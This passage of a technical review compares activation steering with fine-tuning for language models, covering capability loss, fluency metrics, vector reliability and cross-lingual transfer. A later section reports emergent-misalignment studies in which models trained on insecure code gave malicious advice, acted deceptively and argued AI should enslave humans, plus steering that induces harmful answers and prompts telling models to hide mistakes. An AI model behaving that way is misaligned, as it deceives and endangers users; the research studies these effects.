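The Qwen result is about as fair a comparison as this literature offers, because the two methods retain exactly the same amount of ability and differ by 12.8 points in safety. On the Llama model, Steer2Edit has a larger advantage in safety but retains only 69% of the model's original ability, and the GSM8K score fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. A user who wanted only a moderate gain in safety would do better with steering at strength 1.0 than with this edit.

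Another test compared the methods' safety scores at similar rates of refusing harmless prompts. Llama 2 7B Chat refused 60.1% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because they sound risky. Steering at strength 0.5 raised the refusal rate to 65.8% and the safety score from 49.9% to 60.5%. With Steer2Edit, the model refused 66.4% of the harmless prompts and scored 88.1% on safety.

Since Steer2Edit and one of the steering baselines use the same vectors, the gain probably comes from choosing where and when to apply them. Putting the change in the weights isn't enough to preserve a model's abilities. When Sun and colleagues edited every component instead of a selected few, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored zero on all three ability tests. It still scored 58% on truthfulness, compared with 53% after the selective edit. The truthfulness test only compares the probabilities of a true and a false answer,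 so a model can pass it more than half the time even when it can no longer do anything useful.

More selective steering also narrows the gap. Unmodified Llama 2 7B Chat scored 49.9% on safety and 35.5% on ability. AUSteer, which scales a small number of activations, brought those scores to 77.2% and 30.2%, while Steer2Edit brought them to 88.2% and 28.0%. But because each method chose its own components, Sun and colleagues note that the experiment can't separate the effect of that choice from the effect of editing weights instead of activations.

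Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, show how much selectivity can do without any change to the weights. They study steering applied to queries, the vectors that a token compares with the keys of earlier tokens to decide which of them to read. Adding $\lambda r$ to a query changes the attention score of token $j$ by

$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

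where $k_j$ is that token's key and $d$ is the length of the key. If every score changed by the same amount, attention would stay the same, so steering works by changing some scores more than others. This can draw attention away from tokens the model needs. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 typically received 80% of the attention, and stronger steering took more attention away from them.

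Removing every shift in attention would protect the model's capabilities but also remove most of the steering effect, so the method removes only the parts of the vector that move attention from the few important tokens to the rest. The paper reports that this cuts the loss of capability to between a fifth and a seventh of its previous size and keeps over 95% of the steering effect. As with Steer2Edit, the method's designers also ran the tests.

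### Fine-tuning and AlphaEdit as baselines for Steer2Edit

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on the data they had used to build the steering vectors, once with full fine-tuning and once with rank-one LoRA. Full fine-tuning moved the models towards the target behaviour, but with roughly the same trade-off as ordinary steering. In the safety test, it often made the models refuse harmless requests, and Mistral 7B lost a great deal of ability. Rank-one LoRA had almost no effect on any of the three behaviours.

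These results count against the idea that steering inherently preserves capabilities better than fine-tuning, since the two came out about equal. But they are weak evidence about what good fine-tuning could do, because the datasets were deliberately small and training used only examples of the target behaviour. For safety, those examples were refusals of harmful requests, while the steering vector also drew on helpful answers to harmless questions. Without examples of when not to refuse, the fine-tuned models could easily have learned to refuse everything.

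The LoRA result also seems inconsistent with *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, in which rank-one updates were enough to teach refusal. The difference may come from the smaller dataset or the training settings, and probably not from the use of rank one.

AlphaEdit, which restricts weight changes to directions that a protected sample barely uses, produced no useful improvement here. On Llama 2 7B Chat it moved safety from 49.9% to 50.3% and ability from 35.5% to 35.0%, and on Llama 3 8B Instruct it slightly lowered truthfulness. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that its constraint is too restrictive for changing general behaviour. But they applied AlphaEdit only to the MLP of a single layer, whereas Steer2Edit can change heads and neurons throughout the model, so the single-layer limit could equally explain the result.

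Steer2Edit was also tuned more than the steering baselines. Its search began with 125 combinations of three settings and then refined the promising ones for each model, while CAA used a fixed layer a third of the way through the model. Raj's best layers for CAA were mostly closer to 42% of the way through, so Steer2Edit's reported advantage over steering may be somewhat too large.

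## Fluency and coherence in open-ended text

People mostly use language models to write, so damage to a model's prose matters even when its test scores hold up.

### Why multiple-choice scores can miss the damage

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that open-ended steering has to work across a whole response, not just at a single answer token. Suppose steering raises the chance that each token is odd from 0.1% to 1%. A single-token test will barely detect the change, but the chance of at least one odd token in a 200-token answer rises from 18% to 87%.

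That calculation treats tokens as independent, but each token becomes input for the next, so a mistake can lead to more mistakes. Repetition is one example, and it occurs even in unsteered models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in the context raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) finds that this effect is stronger for sentences that the model already assigned a high probability. A steering vector makes words related to its target more likely, so it could easily start a self-sustaining loop of repetition.

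The effects of steering may also accumulate through the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that later tokens can read them through attention. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) argue that steering every token can therefore compound into "oversteering", and they propose changing the cache just once, after the model has read the prompt. But their results show little compounding. Ordinary activation steering lowered the GSM8K scores of six small models by at most about two points, although the steering was towards step-by-step reasoning, which should help with arithmetic.

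In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered the reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B only at paragraph breaks, to discourage needless double-checking. The added vector was as long as the activation, a relative strength of 1, yet the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell only 0.82 points while it wrote 45.8% fewer tokens. On the harder MATH-500, its accuracy fell 3.05 points and it wrote 31.3% fewer tokens. On competition problems, it switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts. Very strong steering seems tolerable on easy problems when applied to few tokens, but these results are little evidence about methods such as CAA that steer every token of an answer.

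Multiple-choice tests can still be a fair guide to how well steering produces the target behaviour. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that difference-in-means vectors did best on most datasets in both multiple-choice and open-ended tests. But the study's judge rated only the target behaviour, not the quality of the writing.

### Perplexity, repetition counts and AI judges

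Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. If the model gave probability $p_t$ to each of the $T$ tokens that actually appeared, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\right)$$

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25. Their product is 1/256, and its fourth root is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal of that root, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

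Researchers use perplexity in two ways. Raj measured how well a steered model predicts ordinary human text. Other studies use an unmodified model to score the text a steered model wrote. This second measure can be misleading because a repetitive loop is easy to predict. If every token in a loop had a probability of 0.9, its perplexity would be only 1.11.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, give some examples, scored by a separate 13-billion-parameter model:

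| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The worst text has the best score. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was zero.

A much simpler measure, the type-token ratio, had a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency. It divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has ten words, six of them different, for a ratio of 0.6. If the model writes the sentence twice, the ratio falls to 0.3. The measure works well here because failed steering often produces loops. It doesn't detect false or irrelevant text if the wording is varied, and it penalizes long answers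 and deliberately simple language, both of which repeat more words.

AI judges can detect more kinds of failure, but they also make mistakes. Macocco and colleagues rated 1,188 samples themselves, and their fluency scores matched the judge's on 1,004 of them. Their instruction-following scores matched on only 817, mostly because the judge gave full marks to answers that merely elaborated on the instruction. A judge that scores one answer at a time also can't detect whether a model gives much the same answer to every prompt, and it can't identify invented details without the source text.

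### Steering summaries

Invented details are easier to catch in a summary because a reader can check it against the original. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Findings of EACL 2026), Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They applied difference-in-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity to 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

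Steering worked for every property except toxicity. Llama 3.1 8B wrote almost nothing toxic until the steering strength reached 2, and by then its summaries were breaking down into repeated toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the steering vector has to overcome.

An AI judge rated 250 summaries at each strength, from 0 to 1, on simplicity, fluency and faithfulness to the source:

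| Steering strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

A steering strength of 0.5 made the summaries as simple as any other strength did, without reducing fluency. Raising the strength to 2 cut fluency by more than half and made the summaries less simple than at 0.5. When steering toward more complex summaries, a strength of −1 produced most of the change and lowered fluency by 0.04 points. For readability, choosing the strength carefully therefore avoids nearly all the loss of fluency.

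Sentiment is harder to change safely, because making a summary of bad news sound cheerful tends to require changing the facts. Human checkers counted contradictions of the source in 25 news summaries per setting. Llama 3.2 1B produced four without steering, and nine or ten when steered towards positive or negative sentiment at strength 1.5. The 8-billion-parameter model went from one to three or four, which could be chance with so few summaries. Braun and colleagues found that these contradictions appear at lower strengths than the repetition does. They can be fluent, so neither perplexity nor the type-token ratio would reveal them.

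Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries. It gave weaker control than steering in small models and about the same in larger ones. Combining prompting with steering also worked well. Gemma 3 12B needed a steering strength of about 1.5 to move average sentiment by half a point on a scale from −1 to 1, but only 0.5 with a matching prompt. At any given strength, the combination damaged quality more than steering alone, but Braun and colleagues recommend it because it allows much lower strengths.

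They also tried a gate that skipped any token already further along the steering direction than the average positive example. On Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage but also weakened the steering effect.

### Steering for honesty and compassion

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses steering to counteract a malicious system prompt, which here means hidden instructions telling the model to conceal its mistakes or be dismissive towards people in distress. The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate good answers from bad ones by their activations. The classifier provides a unit direction $\hat v$ and a boundary $m$. A token with activation $h$ has position $\rho = h \cdot \hat v$ along this direction and counts as misaligned if $\rho < m$.

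They compared three methods:

- Fixed steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Target steering moves each misaligned token to a set position $s$, a shift of $s - \rho$, and leaves other tokens alone.
- Mirror steering shifts each misaligned token by $2\alpha(m - \rho)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the token lands as far above the boundary as it was below.

Target steering can shift borderline tokens much further than mirror steering does. Suppose the boundary is 2, the target is 10 and $\alpha$ is 4. For a token at 1.9, just below the boundary, the shift is 8.1 with target steering and 0.8 with mirror steering.

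The results below are for Llama-3.3-70B. An AI judge scored honesty, compassion and coherence from 0 to 100, and the MMLU columns give the change from the unsteered score of 82.2.

| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
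| Fixed steering | 75 | 89 | about −13 | 78 | 87 | about −7 |
| Target steering | 77 | 87 | −16.4 | 75 | 91 | −3.9 |
| Mirror steering | 62 | 89 | −3.3 | 71 | 95 | −0.1 |

Target steering, the gated method mentioned earlier, lost 16 points by correcting neutral text. The researchers explain that on this model, the activations for ordinary questions lie around or below the honesty boundary, so the method moves them all the way to the target. The target was also extreme, since their setting put it 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer (measured across averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens do). Under compassion steering the same method lost only about four points, and on Qwen3.6-27B it preserved capabilities under honesty steering too. The damage came from a classifier trained only on honest and dishonest answers, which might have drawn a better boundary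 if its training data had included neutral text.

Mirror steering looks much safer than the other methods, but it also had the smallest target effect. For both traits, the methods with larger target effects also lost more on MMLU. The table therefore can't show which method would do the least damage at the same level of honesty or compassion.

The coherence scores are high partly because the researchers chose only settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence obtained with the good prompt, which ruled out any setting that scored below about 85. The multiple-choice test was more sensitive here. Target steering for honesty lowered coherence by eight points relative to the good prompt, and lowered the MMLU score by twice as much.

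The clearest sign of feedback appeared in long conversations. The researchers had the steered model talk for ten turns with a simulated user in distress. Under fixed steering, coherence declined over the conversation, and the share of repeated four-token sequences within a single answer rose from about 4% to 18%. It stayed stable with mirror steering. In five-turn conversations about honesty, this kind of repetition stayed below 5% with all three methods. Strong fixed steering towards compassion lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, close to the limit of 1,024. Many of them therefore probably failed to stop, as some of Raj's did.

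### Fine-tuning and steering on the same concepts

Neither of these studies included fine-tuning, but Macocco and colleagues tested it alongside prompting and three steering methods: CAA; ITI (inference-time intervention), which takes its direction from a classifier; and Linear AcT, which fits a linear map from ordinary activations to those of text about the target. Their "SFT" is rank-2 LoRA trained for 30 steps, so the study doesn't test full fine-tuning.

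The experiments used four models: Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3-3B. Each had a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. One task was to bring each of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf, into answers to requests like "tell a story". The other was to remove toxicity from replies to provocative prompts.

Prompting and LoRA did better than all three steering methods at both adding concepts to a base model's text and keeping it fluent. When steering did insert the concept, the text often repeated in loops. Of the three steering methods, CAA best balanced concept and fluency.

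Steering failed on the instruction-trained models. It hardly changed their text, which is why fluency was nearly perfect. Such models can be steered, as Raj, Vu and Nguyen and many others have shown. Macocco and colleagues applied CAA to the output of every attention layer instead of to the residual stream at one layer, and steering at a different place or strength might have worked.

The ranking reversed for toxicity, which all the steering methods reduced more than prompting or LoRA did. Steering may be better suited to suppressing something than to inserting it, though toxicity was the only case of removal tested.

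### Does training on fluent text explain the difference?

When the example answers in SFT are well written, weight changes that make the model's text clumsy raise the loss, so training discourages them. Learned activation interventions usually have the same training objective. A difference-in-means vector is computed without that objective, so nothing penalizes clumsy text before the user scales the vector to whatever strength gives the desired effect. Yang and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason why learned interventions had better trade-offs in SteerScope.

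The best evidence for this explanation is Xu and colleagues' test on Gemma, in which a trained steering vector far outscored a difference-in-means vector. But their score combines fluency with target effect, so we can't tell how much of the gain was in fluency.

SteerScope also contains evidence against it. One of its methods, SSV, trains a fixed vector on the same kind of fluent answers. On the 2-billion-parameter model, SSV reduced fluency by 0.348 points, compared with 0.260 for a difference-in-means vector, though its concept gain was also more than twice as large. SSV ran at a factor of 2, compared with 1 for LoRA and LoReFT, so the steering may have been too strong for its training to keep the text fluent.

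The number of layers an intervention changes also seems to matter. On that model, the single-layer version of A-PSR lost 0.377 points of fluency, while the version that acts at every layer lost 0.068 and had a much larger effect. Several small shifts may do less harm than one big one, although the single-layer version also used twice the factor. Prompting lost only 0.014 without any training on example answers, so preserving fluency doesn't require such training either.

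Training a model on fluent text doesn't guarantee that its output will be varied. Macocco and colleagues cite two 2020 papers which found that training models to maximize the probability of text made their writing predictable and repetitive. In their own experiments, models trained with LoRA picked up the ornate style of the 400 training sentences. When asked for a myth, the LoRA-trained Qwen3-0.6B began with a dark night and "a lone carrot". They also found that methods that inserted a concept more successfully produced more similar answers. Some of this similarity is unavoidable when every answer has to mention carrots, and some comes from steered models repeating themselves, so the correlation doesn't show how much variety fine-tuning itself removes.

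## Behaviour on inputs unlike the training data

Developers build a steering vector or fine-tune a model on a limited set of examples, but users' requests may be unlike those examples. Suppose a developer wants a model to ask a clarifying question when a request is vague, and every training example is about travel. The intended change should carry over to other topics, so the model should also ask for clarification when a question about tax is vague. It should answer precise tax questions as well as it did before, although it may lose more ability there than on travel. It also shouldn't change in unwanted ways, such as becoming evasive about moral questions.

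A steering vector needs separate tests for whether its effect carries over to new kinds of input and whether it does harm there. For example, a vector with no effect on tax questions would fail to carry over to them but would do no harm.

### Variation from one question to the next

Even on familiar inputs, a steering vector may work on one question and fail on the next. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure this variation. They built CAA vectors from 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's personality or its attitudes, for Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question they computed

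$$m(\alpha) = \mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-)$$

where $y_+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour, $y_-$ is the other answer, and a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Steerability is the slope of $m$ as the strength $\alpha$ goes from −1.5 to 1.5. If $m$ rises steadily from −1 at strength −1 to 3 at strength 1, the slope is 2. A negative slope means that steering works backwards.

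On several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, which the dataset average hides. Part of the variation came from the layout of the question. Tan and colleagues balanced their training data so that the desired answer was A as often as B, but the vector for one kind of corrigibility worked better when the desired answer was B, and the vector for self-awareness worked better when it was A.

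*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 of these datasets. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

Tan and colleagues then tested whether steering vectors still worked when the prompt changed. They built each vector with the ordinary prompt and tested it with an added instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They also built vectors under one instruction and tested them under the opposite one. Vectors that worked well in the original setting usually worked well in the new one, with a rank correlation across datasets of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, steering had a weaker effect under the changed prompts, especially for Qwen. These results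 are encouraging, but the shift was mild because the questions still came from the same datasets and offered two options.

Transfer was also somewhat worse when the two prompts made the unsteered model behave differently (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46). This is a drawback for developers, who mostly want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

### Why some vectors are more reliable

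Datasets that were easy to steer on Llama were usually easy to steer on Qwen too (correlation 0.77). Later work has therefore tried to explain why some datasets are easier to steer than others by studying the activations each one produces.

Braun and colleagues compared the activation difference for each pair of answers with the steering vector, which is the average of those differences. If three pairs give the differences $(4, 1)$, $(4, -1)$ and $(-2, 0)$, the steering vector is $(2, 0)$. The first two differences have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with that vector, but the third points in the opposite direction, so adding the vector on a question like the third would probably push the model away from the behaviour. In the real datasets, closer agreement between the individual differences and the vector was associated with larger effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite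 of the intended effect. Braun (2025) argues in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that vectors fail when a single direction is too simple to capture how the model represents the behaviour.

A signal-to-noise ratio gives a similar prediction:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

The ratio is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of the activations among examples with the behaviour plus the total variance among examples without it. If the vector has length 4 and each group has a total variance of 8, the ratio is $16/16 = 1$. If the standard deviation doubles in every direction, each total variance becomes 32 and the ratio falls to 0.25.

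Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, computed this ratio for six models and 38 datasets. It had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, and the two were still correlated when they controlled for the layer or the dataset. They also built artificial activations with a known direction for the behaviour. In these, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched the true direction, and almost none with how much the directions of different features overlapped. A noisy dataset probably gives a poor vector because the average also includes other differences between the examples.

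A developer can compute the ratio before steering anything, so it can be used to reject bad vectors with little computation. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested their vectors on other questions from the same datasets, which shows that the ratio predicts whether a vector works on familiar prompts. The evidence that it also predicts transfer is indirect and comes from Tan and colleagues, who found that vectors that work on familiar prompts tend to work on altered ones. There is also no single correct direction for a behaviour. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven styles of prompt and tested them all on plain questions. All seven had similar effects on average, although the cosine similarity between two vectors for the same behaviour was sometimes as low as 0.07.

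### Realistic questions

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger shift. They built CAA vectors from multiple-choice questions for Llama 3 8B and 70B, then wrote, with help from DeepSeek R1, 540 new questions resembling what users might ask. These covered nine traits, including honesty, power-seeking and several personality dimensions. Half asked the model to choose between two options and explain its choice, and the rest were open-ended.

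Steering increased the intended answers on held-out questions from the original source, at strengths up to about 2 on the smaller model and 6 on the larger one. On the new questions, it had no obvious effect on the trait. The scores rose very slightly between strengths of −2 and 2. Hao and colleagues call this at most a faint signal.

This is a worse result than Raj's, in which vectors kept a little under half of their effect when the subject changed. Raj's questions stayed multiple-choice, whereas Hao and colleagues changed both the wording and the format, so format may matter more than subject. The test may also have missed some transfer, because Hao and colleagues averaged over nine traits, some of which may have transferred, and used Llama 3 70B to score the answers without checking its scores against human ratings.

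They also conclude that steering damages larger models less, because coherence on the new questions fell much faster for the 8B model as the strength increased. But their MMLU results conflict with this, so the effect of model size remains unsettled. At strength 2, with vectors built from 89 examples, the 8B model's score rose by 3.7% and the 70B model's fell by 8.4%. The same strength may steer one model more strongly than the other, and they used only MMLU's small development set.

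It is less clear whether steering reduces ability more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Most ability tests already use unfamiliar inputs (sycophancy vectors, for example, are not built from MMLU questions), so the losses described in earlier sections all occurred away from the training data. Hao and colleagues measured the probability the steered 8B model assigned to the original model's answers on both kinds of input. At strength 1, steering made those answers less probable on almost every topic in the original datasets and produced no detectable improvement on newly written questions. The clearest sign that distance from the training data matters is still SteerScope's finding that fluency and relevance usually declined more in languages other than English.

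### Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can have the opposite problem, where the model applies what it learned too broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws to the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the trained model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment, and Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) later reported it in *Nature*, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

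According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the *Nature* paper (2026), the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The 20% figure comes from eight selected questions. On 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

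When users in the training conversations asked for the same kind of code for a security course, the broad misalignment did not appear. So the model seems to have learned something about the character of someone who would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

Using LoRA doesn't prevent emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that even rank-one adapters can cause it. The paper also cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially shifts the measured rate for the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. Some answers counted as malicious may therefore only be poor in quality.

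One of the most detailed recent explanations is that training strengthens a "persona" the model already has. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran the same responses through an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker. Nadaf did this for code, medicine, finance and sport, and extracted a few main directions from each. The four sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random directions would.

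Nadaf then removed these directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, which cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. Adding the identified directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

Those are strong results for one model, but the explanation has gaps. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so this method can't yet keep that behaviour while preventing the misalignment. Nadaf also did not reproduce the effect of the security course. Models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, slightly more often than models trained on plain insecure code.

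Other researchers explain the spread differently. Soligo and colleagues, as described in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), argue that training produces broad misalignment because it is easier to learn than the narrow kind. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) looks at how similar the training data and the test questions already are in the original model's representations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the original model matters. Its activations on a question helped to predict how misaligned the answer would be after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning shifted activations in similar ways on training questions and unrelated ones. These accounts could all be partly right, and as of November 2026 *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the cause as contested.

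### Whether steering vectors spread in the same way

If fine-tuning affects behaviour on inputs unlike the training data because it shifts activations in much the same way on every input, a steering vector that supplies the same shift should affect behaviour on those inputs too. Nadaf's injection experiment is an example, because adding directions to an untouched model is steering. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a similar result in which a single difference-in-means direction, taken from a misaligned model and added to the aligned one, produced up to 50% misaligned answers.

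Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, compared the two methods on six models. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code, averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's on the same prompts, and added that vector to the original model at strength 3. These are the percentages of harmful requests in one test set, StrongREJECT, that received a harmful and coherent answer:

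| Model | Unmodified | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

On a second test set, steering also produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning for all six models. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering generally causes more severe misalignment than fine-tuning.

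That conclusion depends heavily on the steering strength. A strength of 3 adds three times the average shift that fine-tuning caused, and on Qwen3.5-27B it was added at four consecutive layers. On that model, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5, where the text had become gibberish. The amplification is clearest on Llama, where fine-tuning slightly lowered the rate of harmful answers but the enlarged vector from that same fine-tuning raised it to 20.5%. A fair comparison would use a strength at which the steered model writes insecure code as often as the fine-tuned one.

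The tests also measured a different behaviour from the one Betley and colleagues found. StrongREJECT consists of harmful requests, so a model can score badly just by refusing less often, whereas emergent misalignment appears in answers to harmless questions. Cao and colleagues cite two earlier studies that disagree on whether the effects of steering spread beyond the targeted domain. Dunefsky and Cohan steered a model towards vulnerable code and got harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions, while Korznikov and colleagues found that their vectors carried over to other domains only to a limited extent.

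Much of the disagreement is probably due to differences in what the vectors encode. Vectors that Cao and colleagues extracted from a model fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect. Steering can clearly extend behaviour learned from narrow training to other inputs when the vector comes from a model with that training, but this is weak evidence about what a vector for, say, shorter answers would do.

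Helpful vectors can also carry over widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested an honesty vector taken from the original Llama-3.3-70B on a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The vector cut that rate to 24.2% with target steering and 20.8% with mirror steering. It still worked in a model whose behaviour had changed a great deal, but it removed at most about half of the misaligned answers.

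### Steering and fine-tuning in ten languages

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* comes closest to a matched test of transfer. It has models judge whether syllogisms are valid. Models tend to confuse validity with plausibility. For example, they label as invalid "all things that have fins live in the desert; dolphins have fins; therefore dolphins live in the desert", although the conclusion follows from the premises.

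The steering in this study is a learned activation intervention. For each of five or six middle layers, the researchers trained a small network to read the activation at the end of a syllogism and predict the activation $\hat a$ that the model would have had if the syllogism used letters ("All A are B") instead of real things. The model then reads the syllogism a second time, with each activation $h$ blended towards the prediction:

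$$h' = (1-\alpha_t)\,h + \alpha_t\,\hat a$$

The strength $\alpha_t$ rises from zero at the start of the syllogism to its maximum at the end. The SFT in the comparison used PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, at rank 16. Both methods used only English training data.

The score penalizes models that rely on plausibility:

$$\mathrm{BPA} = A\,(1 - |A_{\text{agree}} - A_{\text{conflict}}|)$$

$A$ is overall accuracy, and the other two terms are accuracy when logic and plausibility agree and accuracy when they conflict. A model that gets 90% right when they agree and 60% when they conflict has an overall accuracy of 75% and a score of $75 \times 0.7 = 52.5$. Random guessing would score 50, because it has no bias towards plausible conclusions.

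These results all use the same data split. The high-resource languages, which have plenty of text for pretraining, are French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese. The low-resource ones are Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

| Model | Method | English | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Steering | 94.99 | 85.43 | 65.30 |
| | SFT | 98.57 | 84.63 | 70.12 |
| | Chain-of-thought prompt | 81.65 | 57.73 | 55.00 |
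| Gemma-2-9B | Steering | 98.25 | 89.65 | 76.62 |
| | SFT | 98.78 | 93.39 | 76.96 |
| | Chain-of-thought prompt | 69.92 | 58.54 | 53.58 |
| Mistral-7B | Steering | 94.77 | 77.71 | 56.49 |
| | SFT | 88.09 | 78.17 | 53.68 |
| | Chain-of-thought prompt | 34.25 | 34.20 | 49.97 |

The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to reason step by step and ignore plausibility, but the written reasoning often repeated the same mistake. Steering and SFT both did far better than the prompt, and their scores fell in the same cases. On Mistral, neither was much better than chance in the low-resource languages. The researchers also steered three newer models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, which scored 97 to 98 in English, 86 to 90 in the high-resource languages and 69 to 79 in the low-resource ones. They didn't test SFT on these models outside English.

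A further experiment suggests that transfer breaks down at recognizing a valid argument in an unfamiliar language. The researchers trained one network for valid syllogisms and another for invalid ones, and used the correct label to choose between them. Accuracy in the high-resource languages rose to about 100% on every model, so the predicted activation can determine the answer. A classifier trained to recognize validity from English activations lost a little accuracy in high-resource languages and much more in low-resource ones. A model trained with SFT also has to recognize valid arguments, which may be why the two methods decline together.

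Outside syllogisms, stronger steering sharply reduced accuracy on factual subjects such as geography and biology in a multilingual version of MMLU, while accuracy on formal logic was often better preserved. This is consistent with how the method works, which is by suppressing what the words refer to. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by no more than 5% at strengths of 0.4 to 0.6, which worked best for reasoning, and by more than 10% at 0.8 and above. The researchers didn't run these tests on the SFT models, so the study can't be used to compare how much factual knowledge the two methods preserved.

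The intended change transfers about equally well with the two methods. Averaged over the three models in the table, SFT scored 85.4 in the high-resource languages and steering scored 84.3; in the low-resource languages they scored 66.9 and 66.1. SFT was ahead in four of the six comparisons outside English, but with one split of the data and no margins of error, leads this small could easily be due to chance. LoRA and A-PSR were just as close in SteerScope's test across languages. These results give no reason to prefer either method for transfer, but they cover only trained interventions and changes of language. Plain difference-in-means vectors transferred much less well on SteerScope's smaller model.

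## Robustness: safety side effects and later training

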